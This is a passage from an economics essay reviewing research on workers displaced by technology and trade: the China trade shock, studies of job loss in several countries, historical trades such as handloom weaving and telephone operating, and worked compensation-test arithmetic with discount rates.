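| More workers left employment | −4.2 |
| Fewer workers arrived from other areas | −5.8 |
| Total | +21.1 |

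Nearly all of the growth came from people who had not been working in 2000. Many of the young entrants were American-born Hispanics, and the older entrants were largely immigrants taking their first recorded American job. Women accounted for about three-quarters of the net gain in employment, and college graduates for more than 95 per cent. Employment among people without a degree, who had held almost all of the lost factory jobs, did not catch up with that in less exposed areas until 2019.

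The new jobs also paid less. Hospitals, doctors' offices and schools provided more than half of the gains, followed by shops and restaurants. Autor and colleagues divided jobs into thirds by pay, using the national distribution of earnings in 2000. The bottom third accounted for 62 per cent of the net gain in employment and the top third for only 6 per cent. Among workers without a degree, 40 per cent of those in manufacturing had been in the top third in 2000, compared with 23 per cent of those in other industries.

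Places gained many local service jobs after losing the industries that brought in money from outside, which is odd. Autor and colleagues suggest that pensions and public health insurance replaced some of that money. Factory workers grew old where they were, and federal money came in through Social Security and Medicare. Older residents needed nurses and carers, immigrants and young graduates came to do the work, and their children needed teachers. This explanation fits the kinds of jobs that grew, but Autor and colleagues offer it as an idea for further research rather than a result.

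It is also less certain that Chinese competition caused the rebound than that it caused the factory losses. The gain of 35 service and other jobs is two and a half times the loss of 14, and most of it came more than ten years after China joined the World Trade Organization. Exposed areas did not have unusually many children in 2000, so a large generation of local teenagers cannot explain the gain. But the estimated growth in the working-age population falls from 5 per cent to 3 per cent when Autor and colleagues allow for each area's population growth before 1990, so some of these places may have grown anyway.

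### What happened to the factory workers

The people who had worked in manufacturing in 2000 played little part in this recovery. For every 100 of them in an exposed area, about one fewer was working in 2010 than in a less exposed area. By 2019 most of that gap had closed, but they were working in different places:

| Where they worked in 2019 | Difference per 100 manufacturing workers in 2000 |
|---|---|
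| In manufacturing, same area | −1.2 |
| In other industries, same area | +2.5 |
| In any industry, another area | −1.6 |
| All employment | −0.3 |

These numbers are small because manufacturing shrank mainly by taking on fewer young people, much as English bootmaking had. People who were under 18 in 2000 and did not go into factory work account for more than half of the lost jobs. Existing workers who moved to other local industries account for about 14 per cent.

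Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, report that most of the exposed workers stayed in manufacturing until they retired, but their pay grew more slowly. In 2019 exposed workers as a group still earned less than comparable workers in less exposed areas, so they had not been fully reabsorbed.

*Places versus people* reports how workers moved between thirds of the earnings distribution, but gives no average loss in dollars. Workers who began in the bottom third were clearly less likely to be employed later, and in particular less likely to have risen to the top third. Those who began in the middle third were also less likely to be employed or to have moved up, and more likely to have dropped to the bottom. Most of the shortfall in moves to the top third was among people who still worked in manufacturing in the same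 area, so a count of lost jobs would not include them. Workers who began in the top third lost jobs during the first decade but had almost caught up by 2019.

These averages probably understate the harm to people whose own factory competed with China. In the newer research, Autor and colleagues measure exposure by area, so a food packer in the furniture town counts as heavily exposed. In the 2014 study, Autor and his co-authors measured it by the worker's own industry, which may be one reason they found more movement between industries.

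Some people recorded as having left work may instead have become self-employed or moved to one of the seven missing states or the District of Columbia. Autor and colleagues checked tax returns and found that the large majority were out of work.

### Why so few moved away

Fewer workers left exposed areas for jobs elsewhere than left less exposed ones, though economists had expected displaced workers to move away. Within two years of the start of the shock, the difference was four to six workers per 1,000 adults, and in 2019 it was still about three. The fall in departures was entirely among white workers, while departures of Black, Hispanic and other workers, taken together, rose.

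Autor and colleagues discuss several possible reasons but cannot choose between them. Moving costs money, which people have less of after losing a job, and it separates them from relatives who might help. House prices and rents may also fall in a declining area, which makes it cheaper to stay, especially for someone living on benefits. Or the places where a furniture worker would look for work may have been losing factories too. The fall in arrivals gives some support to this last explanation. If workers in one exposed town had usually moved to another, a shock to both towns would reduce both departures and arrivals. But the data do not show where the missing arrivals would have come from.

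Part of the contrast with the Victorian wheat districts is real. Heblich and colleagues point out that the British population was younger and growing fast, many people lived closer to subsistence, and poor relief offered much less than the modern American welfare system. Labourers without work therefore had less choice about leaving.

Part of the contrast comes from the size of the areas used to measure moves. More than two-thirds of the moves between English and Welsh parishes covered less than 50 kilometres. American commuting zones are much larger than parishes, so many moves of that length would fall within one zone, and Autor and colleagues would count those workers as having stayed. Their results therefore show that few people moved far, but provide little evidence about moves across town or to the next county.

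### The dispute over national job losses

The evidence that Chinese competition harmed particular places is much stronger than any estimate of how many jobs the United States lost to it, because comparing areas shows only the difference between them. In the earlier example, the furniture town lost five jobs per 100 residents and the food town lost two, a difference of three. The difference would be the same if the furniture town had lost one job and the food town had gained two. If the towns are the same size, the first case is a serious national loss and the second is a small national gain.

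To get a national total, economists must either make an assumption about the places with little exposure or model the whole economy. *Places versus people* gives no total and stresses that its results are relative. Autor and colleagues give one in their essay, attributing about a quarter of the fall in manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007 to the China shock and putting the loss at 1.5 to 2 million jobs.

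Either the share of a quarter is too low or the figure of 1.5 million jobs is too high. Together they imply that American manufacturing lost 6 million jobs in seven years. The 43 states in the payroll data, which had about 92 per cent of private-sector employment in 2000, lost 4.9 million manufacturing jobs over the whole period to 2019.

Other American firms may have gained from trade with China by exporting more or by buying cheaper parts. A 2019 study by the economist Robert Feenstra and co-authors found that globalisation had on balance increased American manufacturing employment in the 2000s. Autor and colleagues reply that this is hard to reconcile with the steep fall in manufacturing jobs over the same years. Their reply is unconvincing because automation or weak demand could have removed more jobs than trade created.

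American exports to China grew little while imports from China surged. A 2016 study by Daron Acemoglu and co-authors found no clear effect on employment in American industries that bought from the sectors facing Chinese competition, though these industries could have gained from cheaper inputs. It did find job losses in industries that sold to those sectors, such as mills supplying cloth to clothing factories.

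Local comparisons can also miss jobs that firms moved from one area to another. The economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors reported in 2024 that about 40 per cent of the jobs that trade shifted out of manufacturing between 1997 and 2007 were replaced by other work within the same firms. A company might close a factory in a low-wage part of the South and hire designers, managers and marketing staff in a richer city. Counting those hires makes the estimated national loss smaller, but they did little to help the factory workers, few of whom changed sector or moved to another area.

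Critics also object that manufacturing was shrinking long before China's exports took off. Many cities in the American Midwest and Northeast had been losing industry since the 1960s. Adjusting for each area's manufacturing share answers much of this objection, because it compares places with similar amounts of industry but different products. But furniture or clothing could still have been declining faster than food processing for reasons unrelated to China. In several earlier studies, economists checked whether the areas and industries that later faced the most Chinese competition had already been doing worse. They found no sign of this in the large majority of their tests.

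Losses in textiles and clothing are harder to attribute to a single cause. An international agreement had restricted trade in these goods since 1974, and it expired in 2005, in the middle of the China shock. Some of the losses may therefore be due to the end of the restrictions and to competition from other countries as well as China.

The timing also makes it less certain that Chinese competition explains what happened after 2010. Imports had stabilised, yet the gap in manufacturing employment between exposed and unexposed areas kept widening, from eight jobs per 1,000 adults to 14. Exposed factories may have stopped replacing people who retired, which would be a delayed effect of the same competition. But the longer the delay, the more likely it is that something else contributed.

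### Germany, Britain and Finland

Britain's experience was similar to that of the United States. According to the research that Autor and colleagues review, Chinese imports to both countries rose sharply, exports to China grew little, and manufacturing job losses were particularly large. British firms that competed with Chinese imports had slower employment growth, partly because more of them closed.

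Germany lost fewer manufacturing jobs because its firms greatly expanded their exports to China. German industry also gained from cheap imported components, and one group of researchers estimated that these had created many jobs in Germany but not in Britain, France or the United States. But German regions that specialised in products competing with imports lost factory jobs.

Export growth protected German manufacturing as a whole better than it protected the workers who competed with imports. As in Britain and the United States, these workers' earnings grew more slowly than those of comparable workers in other industries. Orders for German machinery do not automatically help a former clothing worker, who may live far from the machinery firm or lack the skills it needs.

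Workers in Finnish industries that competed with China also had slower earnings growth, although they were more likely than comparable workers to change employer or industry. Changing jobs was evidently not enough to restore what they would have earned. The studies covered different years and measured exposure in different ways, so they show the direction of the losses but not whether a Finnish or German worker lost less than an American one.

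## Why some displaced workers recovered better than others

In the table, the share affected is the size of the trade before the shock unless otherwise noted. A dash means there is no good figure.

| Workers | Share affected | Speed | Incumbents | Entrants | Movement between places | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British hand spinners | 8% of the population | About 60 years | Mostly unknown | Women's work still scarce in many parishes in the 1830s | Unknown; most mills were out of reach | Good on places, weak on people |
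| British handloom weavers | About 4% of workers | Pay more than halved in 14 years; most jobs went from 1831 to 1850 | Many stayed on very low pay | Wider choice, including mill work | Some moved; numbers unknown | Good on pay, weak on people |
| English bootmakers | About 3% of workers | About 60 years | Most stayed; pay unknown | Avoided hand work | New jobs mostly in two counties | Good on jobs, none on pay |
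| American shoemakers | About 2% of workers | About 10 years | More left; lower-paid occupations | Sons in lower-paid occupations | No extra long-distance moves | Strong |
| Swedish ironworkers | – | – | Occupations paid about 10% less | – | More moved within Sweden | Fairly strong |
| American ice cutters | Small and seasonal | About 10 years in Chicago | Unknown; many had other work | – | – | Weak |
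| American icemen | Very small | About 20 years | More left; some older men stopped work | Some sons left school early | No clear change | Fair |
| American telephone operators | 2% of working women | Overnight in each city, 59 years nationally | Lower-paid occupations or no job | Most found other work | Some older women moved | Strong |
| American farm labourers | Part of the 30% of men in farming | Decades | A minority left for poorer jobs | Some sons earned less | No extra moves between counties | Fair |
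| Norwegian farm women | – | About 20 years | Little known | Earned less at first, more later | Many moved to cities | Strong on entrants |
| Labourers in British wheat districts | – | About 30 years | Pay unknown | – | More moved, mainly to towns | Strong on moves only |
| American factory workers facing Chinese imports | 14 more jobs lost per 1,000 adults in exposed areas | About 10 years of rising imports | Slower pay growth | Went into other industries | Fewer moved away | Strong on places |

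These entries cannot be ranked strictly because the studies measured losses differently. Twelve cases that differ in several ways at once are also too few to separate seven possible causes. Modern payroll and tax records help because researchers can use them to compare thousands of workers in one country who differ mainly in how they lost their work.

### Why a layoff costs more than a slow decline

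The usual benchmark for how much workers' earnings fall after they lose a job is a 1993 study by the economists Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan. They used earnings records from Pennsylvania to compare long-serving workers who lost their jobs in the early 1980s with similar workers who kept theirs. Years later, the displaced workers still earned about 25 per cent less than they otherwise would have.

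A few very large losses can account for much of the average loss among displaced workers. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) studied people who lost their jobs when West German firms closed between 2000 and 2005. The most common loss over five years was only about three months' pay. Nearly a quarter of the workers ended up earning more than the comparison group, but a minority had catastrophic losses that pulled the average down.

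In *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, Edin, Evans and colleagues (2022) studied people whose occupations shrank, whether or not they lost a job. They followed 877,324 Swedes who were aged 25 to 36 and employed in 1985. They used American employment handbooks to identify occupations, such as typing, that shrank by more than a quarter between 1984 and 2016, and compared the Swedes in those occupations with others of the same sex, age, education, earnings and county. Over the next 28 years, people who had started in declining occupations earned about 5 per cent less in total than this comparison group, and about 2 per cent less than people in similar occupations and industries.

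Edin and colleagues think these figures are an upper limit, because new technology probably raised pay in the comparison group. But people leaving declining occupations may have held down pay in similar ones, which would make the estimated loss too small. When the researchers left out groups in which only some occupations had declined, their estimate rose slightly, to between 3 and 6 per cent.

Part of the gap between 25 per cent and 2 to 5 per cent is arithmetic. Jacobson and his co-authors counted only people who had lost their jobs, while Edin and colleagues averaged over everyone who had started in the occupation. Suppose that 10 of every 100 typists lose their jobs and a quarter of their earnings, while the other 90 lose 1 per cent:

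average loss = (0.10 × 25) + (0.90 × 1) = 3.4 per cent

A small average loss for an occupation can therefore include heavy losses for a few of its members.

The rest of the gap is probably real. When an occupation shrinks slowly, employers can cut many of the jobs through retirement and by hiring fewer newcomers, so people have time to find another job before they lose the old one. *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses* (Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) found that workers who went almost straight from a mass layoff into another job lost no earnings on average, while those who spent a long time out of work had large and lasting losses. Some of the first group may have found work quickly because they were more employable, so time out of work may not explain the whole difference. A factory closure also leaves many people with similar skills looking for work in the same town at once,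 while a slow decline is usually spread over many employers.

Employers also choose whom to lay off. Using Canadian records, Birinci, Park and See (2025) found in *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Job Displacement* that firms disproportionately laid off less productive workers in the run-up to a mass layoff. Some of these workers might have fared worse than their colleagues even without the layoff.

Automation at a single firm usually causes smaller losses than a mass layoff. *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2025) used Dutch records to follow employees whose firms suddenly spent much more than usual on automation, such as self-service checkouts or warehouse systems. Over five years these employees lost a total of 9 per cent of one year's earnings, or a little under 2 per cent of five years' pay. This average, too, includes people who kept their jobs.

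An earlier draft of the Dutch study (2020) covers 35,567 firms and defines a sudden increase in automation spending as a year when its share of a firm's costs was at least three times the usual level. Employees who had been at the firm for three years or more spent about 13 extra days out of work over the next five years, but their daily pay did not clearly fall. By contrast, Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, found that people who lost jobs in Washington State during the Great Recession earned less mainly because their hourly pay dropped and was slow to recover. In *Automatic Reaction* (2023), another version of the Dutch study, Bessen and his co-authors add that automation is more gradual than a mass layoff and displaces far fewer workers.

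### Speed

The two shoemaking cases and the modest Swedish losses fit the idea that a slow decline does less harm. Edin and colleagues count an occupation as declining if it shrinks by at least a quarter in 32 years. An occupation that shrinks by exactly a quarter loses about 0.9 per cent of its jobs a year, well below the roughly 2.5 per cent that retirement alone can absorb. Handloom weaving, by contrast, lost about 9 per cent of its workers a year between 1831 and 1850.

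The speed of change where a worker lives matters more to that worker than the national speed, as it did for telephone operators whose exchanges converted overnight. Turnover matters too. Icemen changed jobs so often that their trade could shrink quickly while pushing out relatively few people who would otherwise have stayed.

Hand spinning, which took about 60 years to disappear, is the main evidence that the speed of a trade's decline doesn't fully explain how well its workers recovered. A slow decline gives people time to find other work, but this helps only if other work exists. The number of workers can also be a poor measure of how fast a trade is declining, since handloom weavers kept their numbers up until 1831 by accepting much lower pay.

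### Age

Older workers usually lose more when they lose a job suddenly. *Workers and occupations in a changing labour market* (Yakymovych, 2023) includes a study of Swedish mass layoffs in which old, less educated workers lost six times as much as young, highly educated ones, though this comparison combines the effects of age and education. In the Dutch draft, automation raised the share of employees who had retired early from about 1.7 to 2 per cent after five years. Telephone operators over 25 and older icemen also became more likely to stop working.

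When new inventions closely matched an occupation's tasks, employment in it tended to fall, and the fall was steeper in older age groups. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found this in *Technology and Labor Markets* by comparing the text of American patents with descriptions of the tasks in each census occupation since 1850. Employment tended to fall even among working-age people already in the occupation, so older workers' losses were not only due to young people avoiding their trade.

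But a slow decline can spare people close to retirement, as it probably did in English bootmaking. Edin and colleagues found smaller losses among Swedes who were 49 to 60 in 1985 than among those aged 25 to 36, probably because most of the older group had retired before their occupations shrank much. People aged 37 to 48 lost slightly more working time than the youngest group, and earlier retirement accounted for about half of it.

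Characteristics such as age leave most of the variation in workers' losses unexplained. Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues report in *Job loss is not always a disaster—but for some, it is* (2025) that older people, women and people with less education usually lose more. But in their German data, losses varied widely even among people of the same age, sex and education who had worked for the same firm.

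### Other income and local jobs

Many ice cutters had another source of income, which probably left them better protected than handloom weavers. But hand spinning was also a sideline in many families, and losing it could still push them onto poor relief. Losing a sideline does little harm only if the main income continues and is large enough to support the family.

American factory workers recovered less well than young women in cities with dial telephones, partly because factory job losses were concentrated in particular towns. In a furniture town, many people with similar experience lost work at the same time, while switchboards had employed only a small part of a city's workforce and local offices were hiring. In the Swedish study of mass layoffs, working in manufacturing and living in a rural area both strongly predicted severe losses.

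Workers in widely dispersed trades could still lose income, as many American shoemakers did even though they lived in most counties. Hand spinners lived almost everywhere, and there were so many of them that a village could lose much of its paid work for women even if it was not a textile centre. A trade's share of local jobs probably matters more than whether the trade is concentrated in one region.

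### Whether workers could use their skills elsewhere

Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, estimate that technological change accounts for 45 per cent of the fall in earnings after job loss in the United States. They argue that the old occupation still exists but now requires skills that the displaced workers lack, so they move to lower-paid occupations that use the skills they have.

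To measure this, Braxton and Taska used online job advertisements to track how much each occupation's computer and software requirements grew between 2007 and 2017. They combined this with survey data on the earnings of people who had lost their jobs. According to their summary, earnings losses were largest in the occupations where these requirements had grown fastest, and this pattern was due to people who changed occupation. Job advertisements are an imperfect guide, because employers may ask for software skills that a newcomer could learn in a week.

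The historical cases mostly fit the idea that displaced workers recovered better when they could use their skills in other jobs. Some women in their early twenties who might have been telephone operators became secretaries for about the same pay, while skill at sewing shoes by hand was worth little in a factory with a McKay stitcher. But usable skills were not enough for a 50-year-old weaver, because mill owners preferred to hire younger people. In the Swedish layoff data, Yakymovych found that people in routine jobs lost more than others because they could not find similar work, and that moving into a non-routine occupation did not reduce their losses.

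A machine that takes over part of a job does less harm than one that takes over all of it. Shoemakers could still mend shoes after machines began making them, but telephone operators had little other work to turn to because connecting calls was most of their job. Liu and colleagues found that, among occupations equally exposed to new technology overall, those with the exposure concentrated in a few tasks did better, because workers could spend more time on their other tasks. The youngest workers benefited most.

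Economists disagree about whether the best or the worst workers in a trade lose more. In a simple model the best lose more, because a top typist who becomes an average cashier takes a large pay cut, while a bad typist had little to lose. Edin and colleagues found the opposite in Sweden, where people in the lowest-paid third of a declining occupation lost 8 to 11 per cent of their earnings. Their explanation is that people who do badly in one job also take longer to find another.

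Using American records, however, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues found in *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement* (2021) that a typical increase in exposure to new technology lowered later earnings by 1.3 per cent on average, but by 2.5 per cent for those who had been among the best paid in their occupation and industry. They mention American glass-blowers, highly skilled workers whose wages had fallen by 40 per cent by 1905 after a machine began making window glass.

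The two results may describe different kinds of technology. In a later paper, *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) separate inventions that save labour from those that make workers more productive. Labour-saving inventions lowered earnings for all exposed workers. The second kind raised employment in the occupation but still hurt some workers, mainly older or highly paid ones. Edin and colleagues studied only occupations that shrank, so they would have missed most of the experts whose skills went out of date in a growing occupation.

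### The state of the economy

Displaced workers do worse in a slump, when fewer employers are hiring. Edin and colleagues found that the yearly losses in declining occupations were largest during Sweden's recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter estimated in 2011 that people laid off in severe recessions lost up to 20 per cent of their earnings over a decade.

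Some of the historical evidence suggests that the availability of other jobs mattered. After telephone exchanges converted to dial, young women's employment fell only where the Depression was worst or manufacturing dominated. Norwegian women left the farms while the public sector was growing.

A good economy alone did not ensure that displaced workers recovered. American workers facing Chinese competition were already falling behind before the recession of 2008, and handloom weavers' pay stayed low even between slumps. Displaced workers benefit from new jobs elsewhere in the economy only if they can reach the work and employers will hire them.

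### Freedom to move

Moving seems to have helped Swedish ironworkers and young Norwegian women, while American factory workers mostly stayed and fell behind. But the people who moved might have done well even if they had stayed, and nobody knows whether the labourers who left the British wheat districts earned more afterwards.

The German study of firm closures suggests that the timing of a move matters more than whether workers move. People with small losses quickly changed industry, occupation and especially region. Comparable people with catastrophic losses eventually made about as many changes, but later. This could mean that delay makes losses worse, or that the people who delayed had received no good offers.

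Workers in a slowly declining occupation may not need to move. Edin and colleagues found that Swedes in declining occupations were, on average, no more likely to move between municipalities or counties, although the lowest-paid third were slightly more likely to do so. Workers mainly adjusted by changing occupation. Only 29 per cent of the whole sample were still in their 1985 occupation in 2013, and starting in a declining one lowered the chance of staying by 4.5 to 11 percentage points.

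Sweden also spent heavily on retraining, which may have kept losses down. But Edin and colleagues report that an earlier, less precise estimate of losses in the United States was similarly modest, so Swedish policy is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### How typical the historical cases are

Historians tend to study trades that machines destroyed, because their destruction led to petitions, riots and official inquiries. Few people write about occupations that shrank by a quarter over a generation without much complaint. In 1985, 13 per cent of Swedish employees worked in occupations that would later decline, and no one has written a history of most of those occupations. Edin and colleagues' estimates are probably a better starting point than the handloom weavers for understanding what usually happens to workers in a declining trade.

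Jonathan Jayes and Benjamin Schneider concluded that adjustment to displacement was often long and costly, and that lower-skilled workers and places with few other jobs suffered most. Their review, summarised in *Like moths to a flame* (Jayes, 2025), is the most systematic of the historical research. They searched four academic databases and 36 journals for work on displacement by technologies adopted before 1980. They screened 3,087 results and kept 114 sources, of which 71 contained usable numbers.

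The best figures are for farm machinery and office work. Jayes and Schneider also found cases that historians had described but not measured, including domestic servants, musicians who lost work to player pianos, and shepherds in Australia and South Africa whom farmers replaced with fences. They read only sources in English, so most of their evidence comes from North America and Western Europe.

Jayes and Schneider's review cannot show how often new technology harms workers, because they searched for research on displacement. Hötte, Somers and Theodorakopoulos (2022) asked a broader question in *Technology and jobs*. They reviewed research on technology since the 1980s and concluded that job creation had more than made up for displacement overall. Their conclusion is about the number of jobs, so it does not contradict Jayes and Schneider's findings about people who lost their jobs.

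Jayes's thesis also describes a case where few people seem to have lost out. He and two co-authors compared people born in Swedish parishes along an early electricity line with people born in nearby parishes without one. By 1930, those from the electrified parishes earned about 30 to 45 per cent more, with the largest gains among people on low incomes. There was no sign of extra unemployment. The 1930 census was only partly digitised, and the comparison would miss a small group who lost their trade. Even so, it suggests that a major new technology need not displace a large group of workers.

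Liu and colleagues avoid selection bias by including census occupations whether or not their histories seemed dramatic. They still find that employment fell where new technology closely matched an occupation's tasks, so historians' choice of sad stories cannot fully explain the evidence of displacement. Their results do not hold for 1880 to 1920, when census-takers changed how they defined occupations. Because they follow age groups rather than individuals and measure jobs rather than pay, they cannot show how much a typical displaced worker lost.

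Historians' choices can also make the past look better than it was. Historians favour people who are easy to find in the records, so they know little about the poorest American shoemakers and almost nothing about individual hand spinners.

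## Whether the gains outweighed the losses

When people say that the gains from a machine or from trade outweighed the losses, they may mean only that total income rose, or they may mean that the winners gained enough to compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. Economists call the second standard the compensation test. A change can pass it even if the losers receive no compensation. Two stricter versions of the claim are that the winners did compensate the losers, and that the losers ended up better off than they would have been without the change.

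### An invented example

In an invented country of 1,000 workers, a new machine costs 100 weavers £20 a year each for ten years, half of their usual income of £40. The other 900 workers earn £80 a year, and cheaper cloth saves each of them £1 a year for 40 years:

gains: 900 × £1 × 40 = £36,000

losses: 100 × £20 × 10 = £20,000

The country comes out £16,000 ahead, but all of the losses fall in the first ten years and three-quarters of the gains come later. Economists usually discount later sums, because money received now can earn interest:

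value today = sum ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

At 5 per cent, £1 in 30 years' time is worth 23 pence today.

Many economists also give more weight to a pound that goes to a poorer person, who is likely to need it more:

weight on the poorer person's pound = (richer income ÷ poorer income)^ρ

If ρ is 0, every pound counts equally, but if ρ is 1, a weaver's pound counts double, because weavers normally earn half as much as the others.

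| Discount rate | Gains | Losses | Losses if weavers' pounds count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | £36,000 | £20,000 | £40,000 |
| 3% | £20,800 | £17,100 | £34,100 |
| 5% | £15,400 | £15,400 | £30,900 |
| 7% | £12,000 | £14,000 | £28,100 |

With equal weights, the gains from the machine exceed the losses at 3 per cent, equal them at 5 and fall short at 7. If each pound the weavers lose counts double, the losses are larger at all three rates. If instead the weavers had earned £80 and the cloth buyers £40, the buyers' gains would count double and would exceed the losses even at 7 per cent.

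The discount rate also affects whether the winners could compensate the weavers. In the first year the winners gain £900 and the weavers lose £2,000, so the winners would have to borrow £1,100 and repay it from later savings. They could afford this at an interest rate of 3 per cent but not at 7 per cent. Interest is a good reason to discount money, though a poor one for caring less about people who live later.

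The weavers are worse off at any discount rate. Each loses £200, and even if they later saved £1 a year on cloth like everyone else, they would need 200 years to make it up.

### Trade with China

Economists have used models of the whole economy to estimate the gains and losses from trade with China. They work out what would have happened if Chinese factories had not become more productive between 2000 and 2007, compare that with what did happen, and express the difference as a percentage of people's consumption. For a household that spends $50,000 a year, a gain of 0.2 per cent is worth $100.

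Caliendo, Dvorkin and Parro (2019), in *Trade and Labor Market Dynamics*, divide the United States into 1,150 labour markets, most of which are a single industry in a single state. Workers in their model can change industry or state, but moving is costly. Galle, Rodríguez-Clare and Yi (2021), in *Slicing the Pie*, use commuting zones instead and let workers change industry but not zone.

In both models, wages adjust until everyone who wants work at the going rate can find it. *Trade with Nominal Rigidities* (Rodríguez-Clare, Ulate and Vásquez, 2026) assumes instead that employers find it hard to cut money wages. In the 2024 draft, manufacturing wages can fall by only about 1 per cent a year. When Chinese competition would push them down faster, some workers lose their jobs.

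| Study | Average American gain | Range | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caliendo and colleagues | 0.2% | −0.8% to 1% across labour markets | About 4% of labour markets in the long run |
| Galle and colleagues | 0.22% | −1.42% to 1.64% across commuting zones | Zones with 15.9% of the population |
| Rodríguez-Clare and colleagues | 0.12% | – | 20 states |

On these figures, trade with China narrowly passes the compensation test. The average gain is least certain in the third model. It would be 0.31 per cent if wages could fall freely, but they fall slowly, which removes almost two-thirds of it. An earlier version, by Rodríguez-Clare and Vasquez (2022), put the reduction at only about a quarter. The gain roughly disappears if the surge in Chinese productivity lasts until 2011 instead of 2007, which fits the persistence of the job losses better.

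Chinese competition raised unemployment more in regions where wages had been harder to cut, which is some direct evidence for slow wage cuts. But including unemployment does not always reduce the estimated gain, and Galle and colleagues found similar results in a version that included it. In that version, trade makes hiring more profitable in the country as a whole, so national unemployment falls even though it rises in the exposed areas.

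The share of places that lost can differ from the share of people who lost, because a commuting zone can gain on average while its furniture workers lose, as Galle and colleagues point out. The figure of 4 per cent from Caliendo and colleagues is also misleading for older workers, because their formula adds up well-being over an endless future. Real wages fall at first in about 47 per cent of their labour markets. A worker of 55 may retire before wages recover, but the formula still includes the gains to later workers in the same labour market. The model also assumes that everyone foresaw China's growth. Such foresight would have helped workers to prepare.

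The models probably also understate the losses in the worst-hit places. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) found that incomes differed much more between exposed and unexposed areas than standard models predict. They concluded that average real income fell in a substantial fraction of commuting zones, even with generous estimates of consumers' gains.

How easily workers can change industry affects the worst losses much more than the average gain. When Galle and colleagues assume that changing industry is harder, the worst-hit zone loses 1.73 per cent, and when they assume it is easier, the zone loses 0.90 per cent. The national gain stays between 0.20 and 0.24 per cent. Galle and colleagues put the worst losses at about five times the average gain in the manuscript and four times in the published version (2023).

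Giving more weight to poorer places lowers the gain only slightly, from 0.22 to about 0.19 per cent when ρ is between 1 and 3, the range Galle and colleagues consider plausible. Weighting mattered far more in the invented example because the weavers were poor and all of them lost heavily. Commuting zones contain both rich and poor people, so their average incomes differ much less than individual incomes do. Weights based on those averages give no extra weight to a low-paid worker's loss in a prosperous city.

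*Accommodating Emerging Giants in the Global Economy* (Huang, Kleinman and colleagues, 2025) also finds a small average gain. It estimates that China's productivity growth between 1960 and 2020 raised American welfare by less than 0.2 per cent. Its model treats the whole country as one typical consumer, so it cannot show whether some Americans lost.

The economists James Heckman and Hanming Fang argue that imports from China mostly shifted American jobs between regions instead of eliminating them, and that the harm was "largely local". If they are right, the case that the country gained overall is stronger, but the people who lost good factory jobs are no better off.

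### What consumers gained

Lower prices are the main benefit of trade with China for most Americans. Jaravel and Sager (2019), in *What Are the Price Effects of Trade?*, used official price records to compare products that faced different amounts of Chinese competition. When China's share of a market rose by one percentage point, consumer prices in that market fell by about 1.9 per cent. They estimate that by 2007 these price cuts had made a typical household about $1,500 a year better off.

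Consumers gained $411,464 for each displaced job. Standard trade models predict much smaller price cuts and would put that figure at about $40,000. In a summary for LSE, Jaravel and Sager conclude that consumers gained enough to compensate every displaced worker, though finding those workers and paying them would be difficult.

The larger figure overstates the country's net gain. Between 44 and 85 per cent of the fall in prices came from American-made goods, mainly because American firms accepted lower profit margins, which moved money from the firms' owners to their customers. If the whole fall in the prices of American-made goods came out of profits, the net gain would be only about $62,000 to $230,000 per displaced job.

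For comparison, The Hamilton Project (2023), an American policy group, estimates that a typical long-serving worker who loses a job earns about $220,000 less by retirement. The sums are not strictly comparable, because buyers may benefit from lower prices for many years. But they suggest that trade with China passed the compensation test by a smaller margin than the headline figure implies.

Jaravel and Sager also found that prices fell more for goods that poorer households buy. The effect was about five times as large for products sold mostly to people without degrees as for other products. Giving more weight to poorer people would therefore increase the estimated benefit to consumers, but it would also give more weight to the losses of low-paid factory workers.

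Displaced workers also bought cheaper goods, but the savings were too small to make up for their lost pay. The Hamilton Project puts the yearly loss for long-serving workers at 15 to 25 per cent of earnings. For someone who had earned $40,000, that is $6,000 to $10,000 a year, compared with a household saving of $1,500. Many manufacturing workers who kept their jobs also lost income because of the slower pay growth that Autor and colleagues found.

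### A British worker of 1810 and the grandchildren

No comparable calculation appears to exist for British industrialisation, but wage records give a rough idea of how unevenly the gains fell across generations. A man who was 30 in 1810 and earned the average wage throughout his life could buy only about 3 per cent more with his pay at 50 than at 30. A grandchild earning the average wage at 30 in 1860 could buy about 40 per cent more than the grandfather could at that age. A handloom weaver the grandfather's age would have lost more than two-thirds of his weekly earnings by the age of 50.

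How much the grandchildren's gains count depends on the discount rate. Someone deciding in 1810 whether to allow the machines would value £1 in 1860 at 23 pence with a discount rate of 3 per cent, and at 9 pence with a rate of 5 per cent. Without discounting, the grandchildren's gains would probably outweigh the weavers' losses, because there were more grandchildren and they were much better off. But a weaver who died in 1840 received none of those gains, and many weavers had no grandchildren.

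The China estimates rely on detailed records of trade, pay and employment, and on a fairly well-defined change in Chinese productivity. A similar calculation for Britain would require an estimate of what would have happened without the machines, which depends on how fast the population would have grown. If it had grown as fast as it did, wages might have fallen, and even a worker of 1810 could be counted as having gained from the machines. If it had grown more slowly, some of the workers' grandchildren would never have been born, and there is no agreed way to count the benefit of having existed.

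Money wages would also miss much of what changed:

- **Hours.** Men earned some of their extra income by working more days, and a shilling earned by giving up a day of rest is worth less than a shilling from higher daily pay.
- **Child labour.** A child's mill wage raised the family's income, but the child might pay for it with lost schooling, exhaustion or injury. Someone would have to put a value on these.
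- **Health.** If a family earned more by moving to a crowded town but its members died younger, the calculation would have to set the extra pay against the lost years.
- **Cheaper cloth.** A price index shows that a shirt cost less, but it may not capture the benefit to a family that could now afford a change of clothes.

A worldwide calculation would also have to include Indian weavers who lost customers to British mills, and the enslaved people in America who grew much of the mills' cotton. Their losses could easily change the result.

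### Poor relief as compensation

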